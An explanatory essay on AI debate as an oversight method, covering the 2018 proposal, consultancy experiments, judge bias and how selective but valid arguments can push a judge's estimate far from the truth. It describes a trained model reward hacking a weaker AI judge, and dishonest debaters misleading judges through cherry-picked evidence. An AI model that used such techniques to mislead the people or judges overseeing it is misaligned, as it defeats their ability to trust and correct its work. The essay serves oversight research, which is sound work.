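# AI debate as an oversight method, and how it fails when arguments for one side are easier to find

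## Debate between two AI systems and what an unbiased verdict would mean

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides who won. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model, and the winner receives the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems, and most later work builds on their design.

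Debate is one answer to the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings of their outputs (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). If the raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one, this training rewards answers that merely sound true. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that completes a research project in the quantitative social sciences. Assessing the project takes human judgment, but even an expert would find the full output very hard to evaluate directly. In a debate, an opponent as capable as the agent might find a weak step and show it to the judge.

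### The 2018 game

The game that Irving and colleagues described has five parts:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

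The agents learn by playing against copies of themselves, as Go programs do. After training, a user needs only the answer from part 2, because an agent that expects a strong opponent should already have chosen an answer it can defend. In this design each agent picks its own answer, so none has to lie. Many experiments assign the sides instead, so that researchers know which debater is defending the false answer.

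The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues (2018) call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, an agent that opens with a false answer will probably lose, and two well-trained agents will both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting.

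### How a dispute narrows

A debate can be short because the opponent chooses which part of an argument to contest. The 2018 paper illustrates this with an example about counting primes. In a small version of it, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice must divide her count between the two halves of the range, and she says there are four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob, who knows the true counts, points to the upper half. Alice divides that into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob points to the second group. Alice says that one of 12 and 13 is prime and that one of 14 and 15 is prime. Bob points to 14 and 15, and Alice has to name the prime. She names 15. The judge checks that 15 is divisible by 3, so Bob wins.

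The judge in this debate checked a few additions and tested one number. If Alice had opened with six, Bob would have had no false half to point to. Each exchange halves the range, so about 40 exchanges would settle a dispute over a trillion numbers.

### The complexity results and their unlimited debaters

Irving and colleagues made the power of this procedure precise by replacing the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one agent hands such a judge a piece of evidence to check, the judge can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once somebody has found them. An opponent extends the range. Alice makes a statement x, Bob replies with y, and Alice can force a win on question q exactly when

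∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when she has some statement to which Bob has no successful reply. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem states that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play by the debaters produces the right answer. PSPACE includes perfect play in any competitive game of polynomial length, and the simulation of a deterministic process over exponentially many steps. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy, and do not expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE.

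*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) gave a second result, on how much the judge must read. It defined debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the input and debate transcript combined, that a judge must read to decide correctly. For an input of n bits, the paper proved that the problems a judge can decide by reading on the order of log n bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some fixed extra information allowed for each input length. Efficient debates can decide this same class of problems, so a judge can decide any of them by reading only a very small part of the input and transcript.

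The proof uses cross-examination. Alice writes out every elementary step of the computation that the judge would otherwise have carried out, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads only Bob's pointer to that step and the three bits involved in it, which is log₂ s + 3 bits for a computation of s steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the figure at around 20 bits for an input of a million bits. The exact number depends on the length of the disputed computation. A million steps need about 23 bits and a trillion need about 43.

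Both theorems assume debaters with unlimited search, so the honest debater finds a winning reply whenever one exists. The example above likewise assumed that Bob knew how many primes lay in each half. For numbers of up to n bits, the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which at 200 bits is far more than any computer can perform. Bob would have to guess which half held the error, even though the judge's task would be no harder than before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem for their bound, and Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, say it remains unclear whether debate works with such debaters. One danger they name is the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly locate.

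### Argument search and consultancy

A real debater finds arguments through argument search, examining a limited number of possible arguments and presenting those it expects to sway the judge. A search asymmetry is a difference in how easily a debater can find arguments for and against a claim, or in how much each argument sways the judge. Irving and colleagues require the two agents to be roughly equal in strength, which self-play achieves by using the same network for both. Even then, one agent may have to defend a side whose arguments are harder to find or less persuasive to the judge.

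Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a simple model in which an honest debater can lose because the debate is too short to prove the true answer. In the model, the world is a list of features, each debater reveals one true feature per turn, and the judge updates correctly on each revealed feature but ignores why the debater chose it. Suppose the question is whether ten particular features all have the value 1, each was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and all ten are in fact 1. The honest debater must reveal all ten to prove it, while the opponent reveals irrelevant features. If each side has five turns, five of the ten remain unknown, and the judge gives the true answer a probability of (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, even though neither side has made a false statement. With ten turns each, the honest debater would have won outright.

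To measure what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues to the judge for one assigned answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, with the consultant assigned the wrong answer half of the time. People played the debaters and consultants, and the judges answered questions about stories they had not read. The judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used AI debaters with human judges. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while accuracy after consultancy was about half. Consultancy also resembles everyday use of AI, because a person deciding whether to accept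 one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026).

### Correct, accurate and unbiased

These experiments report accuracy, the share of correct verdicts over many questions. One correct verdict is weak evidence that a procedure is good, since a bad procedure is sometimes right. Accuracy does not determine bias, which is the average of the judge's verdict minus the truth, with "true" scored as 1 and "false" as 0. Verdicts are unbiased if these errors average to zero over the cases in which the procedure is used. Bias in this sense does not imply prejudice, since even a scrupulous judge will give biased verdicts if the arguments presented are lopsided.

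Take 100 claims, half of them true, and two judges who are each right 80 times.

| | True claims accepted (of 50) | False claims accepted (of 50) | Accuracy | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 40 | 10 | 80% | 0 |
| Judge B | 49 | 19 | 80% | +0.18 |

Of Judge B's 20 mistakes, 19 were false claims it accepted. Estimating the share of true claims from the verdicts would give 50% for Judge A and 68% for Judge B. Judging more claims of the same kind would make the 68% estimate more precise but would not correct it. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* similarly distinguishes noise in human judgments, which enough sampling can overcome, from systematic error, which needs some other remedy.

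An average error of zero doesn't show that a judge is accurate either. A coin toss achieves it on these 100 claims with an accuracy of 50%. The average error also depends on how many of the claims are true. If 90 were true and Judge A still erred on one in five claims of each kind, it would reject 18 true claims and accept 2 false ones, for an average error of −0.16.

Judge B closely resembles a real AI judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 propose answers to visual logic puzzles while an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged whether each answer was right. In one condition, the judge saw only the answer. In another, the proposer also defended its own answer, which is a form of consultancy. In the debate condition, a critic joined in and could agree or disagree with the proposer. The table gives percentages of about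 119 puzzles, and the last column is wrong answers accepted minus right answers rejected.

| What the judge saw | Errors | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 37.0% | 16.0% | 21.0% | −5 |
| Answer and proposer's case | 30.3% | 27.7% | 2.5% | +25 |
| Debate with a critic | 19.3% | 18.5% | 0.8% | +18 |

The judge made the fewest errors after debate. It was closest to unbiased when it was given no arguments, but it also made the most errors then. In 22 of its 23 errors after debate, the judge accepted a wrong answer. This may be partly because it often heard no opposing argument, since the critic agreed with 24 wrong answers and objected to only two right ones. These results come from one pair of models on a small set of puzzles, but Elasky and colleagues found that wrongly accepted answers made up at least 70% of the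 errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of models and formats they examined.

The direction of a judge's errors matters most when its verdicts serve as training rewards. Accepting a wrong answer trains the model to repeat flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker, unchanging AI judge. Without an opponent, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. Training a critic alongside the model largely prevented this. But in preliminary runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer arguments and won on almost every problem. The judge was now erring by rejecting correct answers, and the researchers had to cap the critic's length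 to restore the balance.

### The assumption that lying is harder

The central claim of "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) is that defending a falsehood is harder than exposing it, so arguments are easier to find for the true side. The rest of the case for debate depends on this claim. Even if it holds for most questions, verdicts could still be biased, because the exceptions may all favour the same side.

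In the small experiment in the 2018 paper, some false answers were easier to defend than others. Two AI players saw an image of a handwritten digit that the judge could not see. One defended the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels, six in all. The judge, an image classifier, recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% when the debaters chose the pixels. Its errors with random pixels were spread fairly evenly over the digits, but the lies that succeeded in debate were concentrated on 8 and 9. A liar could readily pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that players could reveal only pixels belonging to the written strokes, which prevented an honest player from refuting an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a line.

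## How a one-sided search for arguments misleads an estimate

In the digit game, a liar could mislead the judge by revealing only real pixels. Similarly, *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes sums for which a person who presents only correct calculations can push a reasonable estimate far from the true value. In the simplest of these examples, one person searches for calculations without an opponent, so they show the problem that a second debater would have to correct.

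### Estimates that later arguments can revise

The examples concern a heuristic estimator, a hypothetical program that uses a set of arguments about a precisely defined quantity to make a best guess at its value. Further arguments can change the guess.

Mathematicians already reason this way informally. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number between 1 and N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is extraordinarily hard to calculate, but if nothing suggests that the two events are related, one can multiply:

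1/ln N × 1/ln N = 1/(ln N)².

Multiplying the probability that a number n is prime by the probability that n + 2 is prime predicts about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. That number grows without limit, so there should be infinitely many pairs. Christiano and colleagues call the multiplication step the presumption of independence, which means treating two things as unrelated until an argument shows how they are related.

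Much less has been proved. In September 2026 the best proved result was that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186. In *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026), the OpenAI researcher who obtained this result with AI said that a proof for a difference of 2 was still a long way off. After looking at a sample of Wikipedia's unsolved problems in number theory, Christiano and colleagues guessed that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of them. They caution against taking the figure too seriously without a formal test of which heuristic arguments are sound.

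Heuristic estimates are easier to get than proofs because they ignore any relationship that nobody has noticed yet. For example, multiplying the chance that x is prime by the chance that x + 1 is prime predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. For twin primes, x and x + 2, the known corrections are much smaller and together raise the estimate by about 30%.

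An estimate can also miss by chance. The method predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and there are four.

### Why a valid argument can make an estimate worse

A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and reports whether the statement is proved, disproved or still open. The question stays open until the checker receives a valid proof, which settles it and so never takes the user further from the truth, regardless of who wrote it or why. By contrast, a heuristic estimator has to return a number at every stage, even before it has received any arguments.

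Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- It returns the correct value for a constant.
- Its estimates add up, so that its estimate of X + Y is its estimate of X plus its estimate of Y.
- It respects proofs. Given a proof that a quantity is at least zero, it never returns a negative estimate.
- Irrelevant arguments do not change its estimates.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
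- It presumes independence where no argument suggests a relationship.

They know of no estimator that has all six properties. They left out a seventh, that each further argument brings the estimate closer to the truth, because they expect even an ideal estimator to lack it.

A correct proof can make an estimate less accurate. For example, a sum A + B + C might consist of three numbers that are each either +1 or −1. With no other information, the estimate for each number is 0, and so is the estimate for the sum. If someone proves that A = 1, the estimate for the sum rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the estimate's error from 1 to 2.

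The argument here is a valid proof. A proof checker would accept it and could correctly conclude that the sum lies between −1 and 3. The harm comes from using the proof to update a guess about the two numbers whose values it does not determine.

A randomly chosen argument of this kind still helps more often than it hurts. Once A is known to be 1, B and C have four equally likely combinations, and the new estimate is closer to the true sum than the old one in three of them. Its errors also average to zero over all the combinations, so it is unbiased. The estimate becomes biased if a searcher looks at all three numbers and reveals every +1 but no −1. It then equals the number of +1s, which averages 1.5 over the eight possible combinations, while the true sum averages 0. The estimate is therefore 1.5 too high on average, even though every revealed number is correct.

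### Revealing only the terms with one sign

The general form is a weighted sum

X = Σ α(x) f(x),

with known weights α(x) and unknown values f(x). Christiano and colleagues assume that the estimator starts with a guess of 0 for every f(x) and treats the values as unrelated. Only an argument that computes f(x) changes the guess for f(x). The estimate of X is therefore the total of the terms computed so far, with the rest counted as zero.

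If a searcher computes the terms of a sum but presents only the positive ones, the estimate exceeds the true sum by the total size of the omitted negative terms. The presented terms are cherry-picked arguments, because each is valid but the searcher selected it to move the estimate in the desired direction.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that adds the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any digit is calculated, the natural guess is 4.5 for each of the 20 digits, or 90 in total. The true total is 78. The first digit is a 5, which moves the estimate slightly the wrong way, to 90.5, but someone who works through all 20 reaches 78. If a searcher presents only the nine digits that are 5 or more, and the rest stay at 4.5, the estimate rises to 109.5. Presenting only the eleven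 smaller digits lowers it to 58.5.

The possible error grows with the number of terms. Suppose that a sum has n terms, each equally likely to be +a or −a. Its standard deviation, which measures how far the sum typically falls from zero, is

ε = a√n.

The positive terms alone add up to about na/2 = ε√n/2. Cherry-picking can therefore produce an error of order ε√n, the standard deviation times the square root of the number of terms.

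For instance, with 10,000 terms of +0.01 or −0.01, the standard deviation of the sum is 1. If 5,050 of the terms are positive and 4,950 are negative, the true sum is 1. A searcher who wants a high estimate reveals the positive terms first.

| Terms revealed | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 |
| 100 positive | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 positive | 10 | +9 |
| All 5,050 positive | 50.5 | +49.5 |
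| All positive and 2,500 negative | 25.5 | +24.5 |
| All 10,000 | 1 | 0 |

The estimate passes through the correct value after 100 terms, but the estimator has no way of knowing to stop there. With just over half of the terms revealed, the error is almost 50 standard deviations, whereas a random half would typically leave an error of about 0.7 standard deviations. The cherry-picked estimate becomes reliable only once the estimator has nearly all the terms.

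The errors in the table arise even when each revealed term changes the estimate only by its own amount. Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in estimators that work this way and don't generalise from the revealed terms. An estimator that did generalise would do even worse, since a sample of only positive terms suggests that the hidden ones are positive too.

### A series whose estimate never settles

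In a finite sum, revealing every term eventually repairs the damage. An infinite series has no last term. Christiano and colleagues consider

X = Σ f(x)/xˢ, for x = 1, 2, 3, …,

where each f(x) is +1 or −1 with equal probability and s is a fixed number between 1/2 and 1.

The lower limit on s makes X finite. The variance of the series is Σ 1/x²ˢ, which is finite whenever 2s is greater than 1, and it follows that the series adds up to a finite number with probability 1. The upper limit makes one-sided selection unlimited. About half of the terms are positive, and their expected total is

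Σ 1/(2xˢ),

which is infinite when s is less than 1. The negative terms likewise add up to minus infinity. X is finite only because the two kinds of term cancel as the series goes along.

When s = 2/3, X has a standard deviation of about 1.9. Revealing roughly the first 210 positive terms brings the estimate to 10, more than five standard deviations from zero. Revealing roughly the first 154,000 brings it to 100. About 1.2 million negative terms would then take it down to −100. Each reversal needs more terms than the one before, but it is always possible, because after any finite number of revealed terms the remaining positive ones still add up to infinity and the remaining negative ones to minus infinity. Even if a large body of earlier arguments had brought the estimate to the correct value, revealing enough further terms from one side could still move it far away.

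The effect of a one-sided search is closely related to the Riemann rearrangement theorem. If a series converges only because its positive and negative terms cancel, reordering the terms can make it add up to any total. In the estimation problem, the searcher controls the order in which arguments are considered.

If s were greater than 1, the sizes of all the terms would add up to a finite total, and selecting among them could not cause an error larger than that total. For s = 2, that total is about 1.64.

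### Why a proved bound does not help

A proved bound on X rules out some bad estimates. If a proof shows that X lies between −1 and 1, an estimator that respects proofs cannot return 100. But Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the estimate still does not settle down within those limits.

The example uses a clipping function σ, which leaves any number between −1 and 1 unchanged, turns anything above 1 into 1, and turns anything below −1 into −1. The quantity is

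X = inf_n sup_{N>n} σ( Σ f(x)/x^(2/3) ),

where the inner sum runs from x = 1 to N and each f(x) is again +1 or −1. When the series converges, X is just its clipped total. The more complicated expression ensures that X has a value even if the series does not converge, so the bound from −1 to 1 holds for every possible f.

A searcher can move the estimate from one end of this range to the other:

1. The searcher reveals negative terms until the revealed terms total less than −100.
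2. The estimator has no information about the signs of the remaining terms. Their variance is at most about 3.6, so the chance that they add up to more than 99 is below 0.1%. The chance that any of their partial sums ever exceeds 99 is below 1%.
3. X is therefore almost certainly −1 on the available information, and the estimate falls close to −1.
4. The searcher reveals positive terms until the revealed terms total more than 100. By the same reasoning, the estimate rises close to 1.
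5. Enough negative terms remain to repeat the process, and it can continue forever.

The true value could be 0.3 throughout while the estimate swings across almost the whole range. The bound only limits the error to the width of that range. At each extreme, the estimator assigns a probability of more than 99% to the value it is near, so its confidence doesn't show whether the estimate is wrong. A judge's probability that a claim is true is also bounded, between 0 and 1, but the example shows that such a limit is not enough to make an estimate reliable.

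### Which quantities are vulnerable

All of this assumes that the estimator learns about f only by computing individual values. A pattern in f could change the result. If the signs in the series alternated, +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, a short proof of this would establish every term. The estimator would then learn nothing new from being shown a selection of positive terms.

Christiano and colleagues expect the twin prime estimate to be robust in much the same way. Any argument that changed it substantially would be a major discovery in number theory, so if someone produced one merely by searching for misleading arguments, the likeliest explanation would be a fault in the estimator. Their formal goal is that, for a heuristic argument with the answer μ, there should be some version π of it for which

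Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ) ≈ μ

whenever π is among the arguments π₁, …, πₙ. Here Ẽ is the estimator's output. Once it has received π, further arguments should hardly move it, even if an adversary chose them. In the series with random signs, no finite collection of revealed terms can play the part of π.

The estimator also has no information about how the searcher chose the arguments. A person who knew the searcher was revealing only positive terms could infer that many hidden terms were negative. Christiano and colleagues accept that robust estimates from untrusted arguments would require this kind of inference, which their estimator cannot make.

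The trouble seems to them to be confined to "poorly behaved" quantities, though they have no theorem showing that other quantities are safe. They suggest that some counterpart of absolute integrability might guarantee that estimates settle. For a series, the corresponding condition is that the sum of the terms' absolute values is finite. They do not know how to define such a condition for quantities in general, and they find it disappointing that a proved bound is not enough. They write that if a subtler form of cherry-picking affected arbitrary quantities, it would call into question the whole project of formalising heuristic arguments.

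Even with such a condition, an estimate might settle only after very many arguments. The sum of 10,000 terms is finite whatever signs its terms have, and its estimate was still wrong by 49.5 when more than half of them were known. That sum is vulnerable because its terms are large in total but mostly cancel out. A practical question may have the same structure if many considerations point each way and the answer depends on a small difference between them, although these examples do not show how common such questions are.

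Adding an opponent who reveals the terms that the first searcher leaves out does not always correct the estimate. Christiano and colleagues describe a series in which two opposed searchers still drive the estimate to infinity.

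## When two opposed searches cancel and when they do not

Adding an opponent removes much of the error from a one-sided search, but some bias can remain even when both debaters play perfectly. Christiano and colleagues show this with an infinite series, but a finite sum can show the same problem using only addition.

### Three hundred hidden terms

In an invented example, a judge estimates the sum of 300 hidden terms. Of these, 100 are worth +2 and 200 are worth −1, so the true total is 0. The judge's estimate starts at 0 and changes by the value of each term a debater reveals. One debater wants a high estimate and the other a low one. They take turns revealing one term each, and neither can misreport a value.

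In each of the first 100 exchanges, the high side reveals a +2 and the low side a −1, so the estimate rises by 1 each time, reaching +50 after 50 exchanges and +100 after 100. By then the high side has revealed every +2, and the 100 terms still hidden are all −1. The estimate returns to 0 only when the judge has seen all 300 terms.

The opponent does help, because without one the high side could have brought the estimate to +200 by revealing its 100 terms. But each of the first 100 exchanges makes the estimate worse.

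The estimate also gives no information about the terms still hidden. If 200 terms had been worth +2 and only 100 worth −1, the true total would have been 300, but the first 50 exchanges would have looked the same. They would have looked the same for any sum with at least 50 terms of each kind.

Suppose the judge has to decide whether the total exceeds 10 for each of many such sums. Each term independently has a one in three chance of being +2, and the total exceeds 10 in about a third of the sums. A judge who decides after 50 exchanges will accept the claim that it does almost every time, so nearly all the judge's errors will be accepting false claims.

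Anyone who knows the rules can predict this error. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano and colleagues argue that a good estimator should be unable to predict its own errors. Its present estimate should be its best guess of what it will estimate after hearing more arguments. The judge in the example meets this standard if the terms arrive in a fixed order, because each term is worth 0 on average. The judge fails it in the debate, because each exchange always raises the estimate by 1. The judge adds up the terms the same way in both cases, and only the choice of terms differs.

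### Two debaters who agree on a wrong answer

Kovařík and Carey analysed debates in which evidence adds up in this way. In their version, each argument is independent evidence on a yes-or-no question and shifts the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no") by a fixed amount. Each debater does best by presenting its strongest remaining evidence. The judge's final error in log-odds is the difference between the amounts of evidence the two sides have left unsaid.

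The same accounting works for the 300 terms. After 50 exchanges, the high side has yet to present terms worth 100 in total, and the low side has yet to present terms worth 150, so the estimate is too high by 50. A short debate can therefore be accurate even if both sides leave a great deal unsaid, provided that what they leave unsaid is worth the same in total.

In the 2018 game, the debaters choose their own answers. Kovařík and Carey reward each debater for answering closer to the judge's final belief than the opponent does. They prove that in additive debates, optimal debaters both choose the answer the judge will reach. In a debate of 50 exchanges about the 300 terms, that answer is 50. The correct answer is 0, but a debater who gave it would lose. Agreement between the debaters is therefore weak evidence that their answer is true.

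Kovařík and Carey suggest checking for unreliable debates by reversing the speaking order and seeing whether the result changes. This works well on one of their examples, where the judge must decide whether an odd number of features have the value 1. All of the features are 1, but the judge starts out nearly certain that each is 0. Each newly revealed feature flips the judge from one confident answer to the other, so the last speaker can choose the verdict. But reversing the order would not expose the bias in the 300-term debate, where the estimate after 50 exchanges is +50 whichever side begins.

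### The series that debate drives to infinity

Christiano and colleagues' example uses the same kind of series as their one-sided examples,

X = Σ f(x)/xˢ, for x = 1, 2, 3, …,

with s between 1/2 and 1. Each f(x) is now 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. These values have an average of zero and a variance of 2, so the estimator again starts from 0 and X is again finite with probability 1.

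One debater chooses arguments to make the estimate large and the other to make it small. If both look ahead perfectly, the result is

max over π₁, min over π₂, max over π₃, … of Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ),

where Ẽ is the estimator's output and each argument π computes one term. All the arguments have equal length, so neither side gets more room than the other. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Each side reveals its largest remaining favourable term. The weights 1/xˢ shrink as x grows, so this is always the earliest one.
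2. About one term in three has the value 2. The k-th of these lies near x = 3k.
3. About two terms in three have the value −1. The k-th of these lies near x = 3k/2.
4. The k-th exchange therefore changes the estimate by about 2/(3k)ˢ − 1/(3k/2)ˢ = (2 − 2ˢ)/(3ˢkˢ).
5. This is positive, because 2ˢ is less than 2 when s is less than 1.
6. The sum of 1/kˢ over all k is infinite when s is less than 1, so the estimate grows without limit.

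The high side has to go twice as far along the series for each term, which divides the term's weight by 2ˢ. But each of its terms has twice the value, which more than makes up for the lower weight, so the high side gains a little in every exchange.

The size of the bias is easier to see from how much of the series each side has covered. After K exchanges, the high side has revealed every 2 up to about x = 3K, and the low side has revealed every −1 up to about x = 1.5K. The judge has a complete record of the first 1.5K terms and makes no error there. From 1.5K to 3K the judge has seen only the positive terms. On average these add up to

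(2/3) Σ 1/xˢ, for x from 1.5K to 3K.

For s = 3/4 this is about 0.558 K^(1/4). The average error is about 3.1 after 1,000 exchanges and 17.7 after a million, while the standard deviation of X is about 2.3. The terms beyond x = 3,000 typically add up to about 0.3 in either direction, so they do not explain the gap after 1,000 exchanges.

The bias grows slowly, doubling each time the number of exchanges rises sixteenfold, but it has no upper limit. It is much smaller than the error from one searcher. If the high side alone had revealed 2,000 terms, the estimate would have reached about 21 on average. Adding an opponent removes roughly 85% of that error in the same number of terms.

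The same fault can occur even when the error stays finite. At s = 1, just outside the range that Christiano and colleagues use, the positive terms between 1.5K and 3K total about (2/3) ln 2, or 0.46, however large K becomes. The estimate then settles at a value that is on average 0.46 too high, and more debate never corrects it. When s is greater than 1, the total of these terms shrinks toward zero as K grows, and so does the bias.

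A proved bound on the answer would not guarantee that debate settles either. Christiano and colleagues note that combining this example with their clipped series, whose value must lie between −1 and 1, can produce a debate that oscillates forever. For instance, the large, rare terms could favor the high side over one long stretch of the series, then the low side over a far longer one, and so on, so that the advantage passes back and forth between the two debaters.

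### The symmetry condition

The paper works out only the values 2 and −1, but its set-up extends easily to others. Let f(x) be a positive number a with probability p, and otherwise a negative number that makes the average zero, which has to be −ap/(1 − p). The k-th favourable terms now lie near k/p for the high side and k/(1 − p) for the low side. The k-th exchange changes the estimate by about

(ap/kˢ) × (p^(s−1) − (1 − p)^(s−1)).

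The exponent s − 1 is negative, so p^(s−1) is larger when p is smaller. The estimate therefore drifts upwards if p is below 1/2 and downwards if p is above 1/2. In both cases the drift favours the side whose arguments are rarer and individually larger, whether or not that side is right.

The table gives the average error for s = 3/4. In each row the values have a variance of 2, so X always has a standard deviation of about 2.3.

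| Chance of a positive value, p | Positive value | Negative value | Error after 1,000 exchanges | Error after 1,000,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.24 | −0.47 | +7.2 | +40.3 |
| 0.33 | 2 | −1 | +3.1 | +17.7 |
| 0.40 | 1.73 | −1.15 | +1.9 | +10.6 |
| 0.50 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 1 | −2 | −3.1 | −17.7 |

Debate works when p = 1/2. Chance still puts one side slightly ahead, because the first few thousand terms rarely contain equal numbers of each sign. After K exchanges the imbalance is typically of the order of √K terms, each of size near 1/Kˢ. Their total is of the order of K^(1/2−s), which shrinks to zero because s is greater than 1/2, so the estimate converges to X.

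This covers the series of +1s and −1s that a single searcher could push as high or as low as it liked. Adding an opponent with equal turns completely fixes that problem, but a modest asymmetry is enough to bring it back, as the row for p = 0.40 shows.

Both debaters in these examples know every term and choose perfectly, so a difference in skill does not cause the bias. They meet Irving and colleagues' requirement that debaters be about equally strong. Training the low side further would change nothing, since it already uses the best strategy the rules allow.

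### Equal turns and equal ground

The error arises because equal numbers of arguments cover unequal shares of each side's terms. In the 300-term sum, 50 exchanges reveal half of the +2s but only a quarter of the −1s. The judge counts all hidden terms as zero, although the low side's hidden terms are worth more in total.

Giving the high and low sides turns in the ratio p to 1 − p fixes this. With p = 1/3, the low side gets two turns for each turn of the high side. Each round in the 300-term debate then consists of +2, −1 and −1, so the estimate stays at 0. In the infinite series, both sides reach about the same value of x after any number of rounds, and the estimate converges to X.

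But someone must know p exactly to set the ratio. Suppose the debate's organisers believe that p is 0.40 when it is 1/3, and so give the high side two turns for every three of the low side. For s = 3/4, the average error after 2,000 terms falls from 3.1 to about 1.3, but it still grows without limit as more terms are added.

In the repaired debate about the 300 terms, the ratio of turns removes the bias on average over such sums, because 0 is the right guess on average, but it does not help the judge distinguish one sum from another. If the sum had contained 120 terms of +2 and 180 of −1, its true total would have been 60. With one turn for the high side against two for the low side, the estimate would still have stayed at 0 until the low side ran out of terms, after 270 of the 300. The infinite series is more informative because its terms have different weights and the judge learns where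 along the series each side's terms lie.

Another rule does not require knowing p. Both debaters work on the same stretch, say terms 1 to 100, and each reveals everything favourable in it before either moves on. The number of turns each debater takes then depends on how many terms in the stretch favour its side. But the judge has to read every term in the stretch, so the debate no longer saves any reading. One honest assistant could have produced the same result by reading the terms out in order, although an opponent may still be useful for pointing out omissions. The rule also requires a list of the terms that both debaters can go through together.

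A similar problem arises when it takes more facts to answer an attack than to make one. In an example that Kovařík and Carey call distracting evidence, one debater reveals an unlikely problem with the true answer, and the judge's estimate drops to 0. The opponent can restore it by revealing an equally unlikely fact that removes the problem. If each problem takes one fact to remove, the honest debater can keep up but has no turns left for the main case. If each takes k facts, the dishonest debater can raise problems k times as fast as the honest one can answer them. Allowing k replies per attack would restore the balance, but this again depends on a number that the judge may not know.

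### Random samples of the same terms

A judge who wanted to know the 300-term sum could ignore the debaters and look at terms picked at random. After 100 random terms, the running total typically differs from 0 by about 12, and these errors average to zero over repeated samples. The debate's error after 100 terms is +50. After 200 terms, the random total is still typically off by about 12, but the debate's error has grown to +100.

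*Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) explains that estimates based on random samples are unlikely to be far off because such samples are representative with high probability. The same comparison for the infinite series, with s = 3/4 and values of 2 and −1, gives the following average errors.

| How the terms are chosen | After 2,000 terms | After 2 million terms |
|---|---|---|
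| High side alone | +21 | +130 |
| Debate, equal turns | +3.1 | +17.7 |
| Debate, two high turns to three low | +1.3 | +7.3 |
| Debate, one high turn to two low | 0 | 0 |
| Random two thirds of the first 3,000 or 3 million | 0 | 0 |

The random estimates in the last row are still typically off by about 1.3, mainly because a random selection may leave out some of the heavily weighted early terms. If the judge read the first 2,000 terms in order instead, the estimate would typically be off by only 0.3. Neither error grows as the judge reads more.

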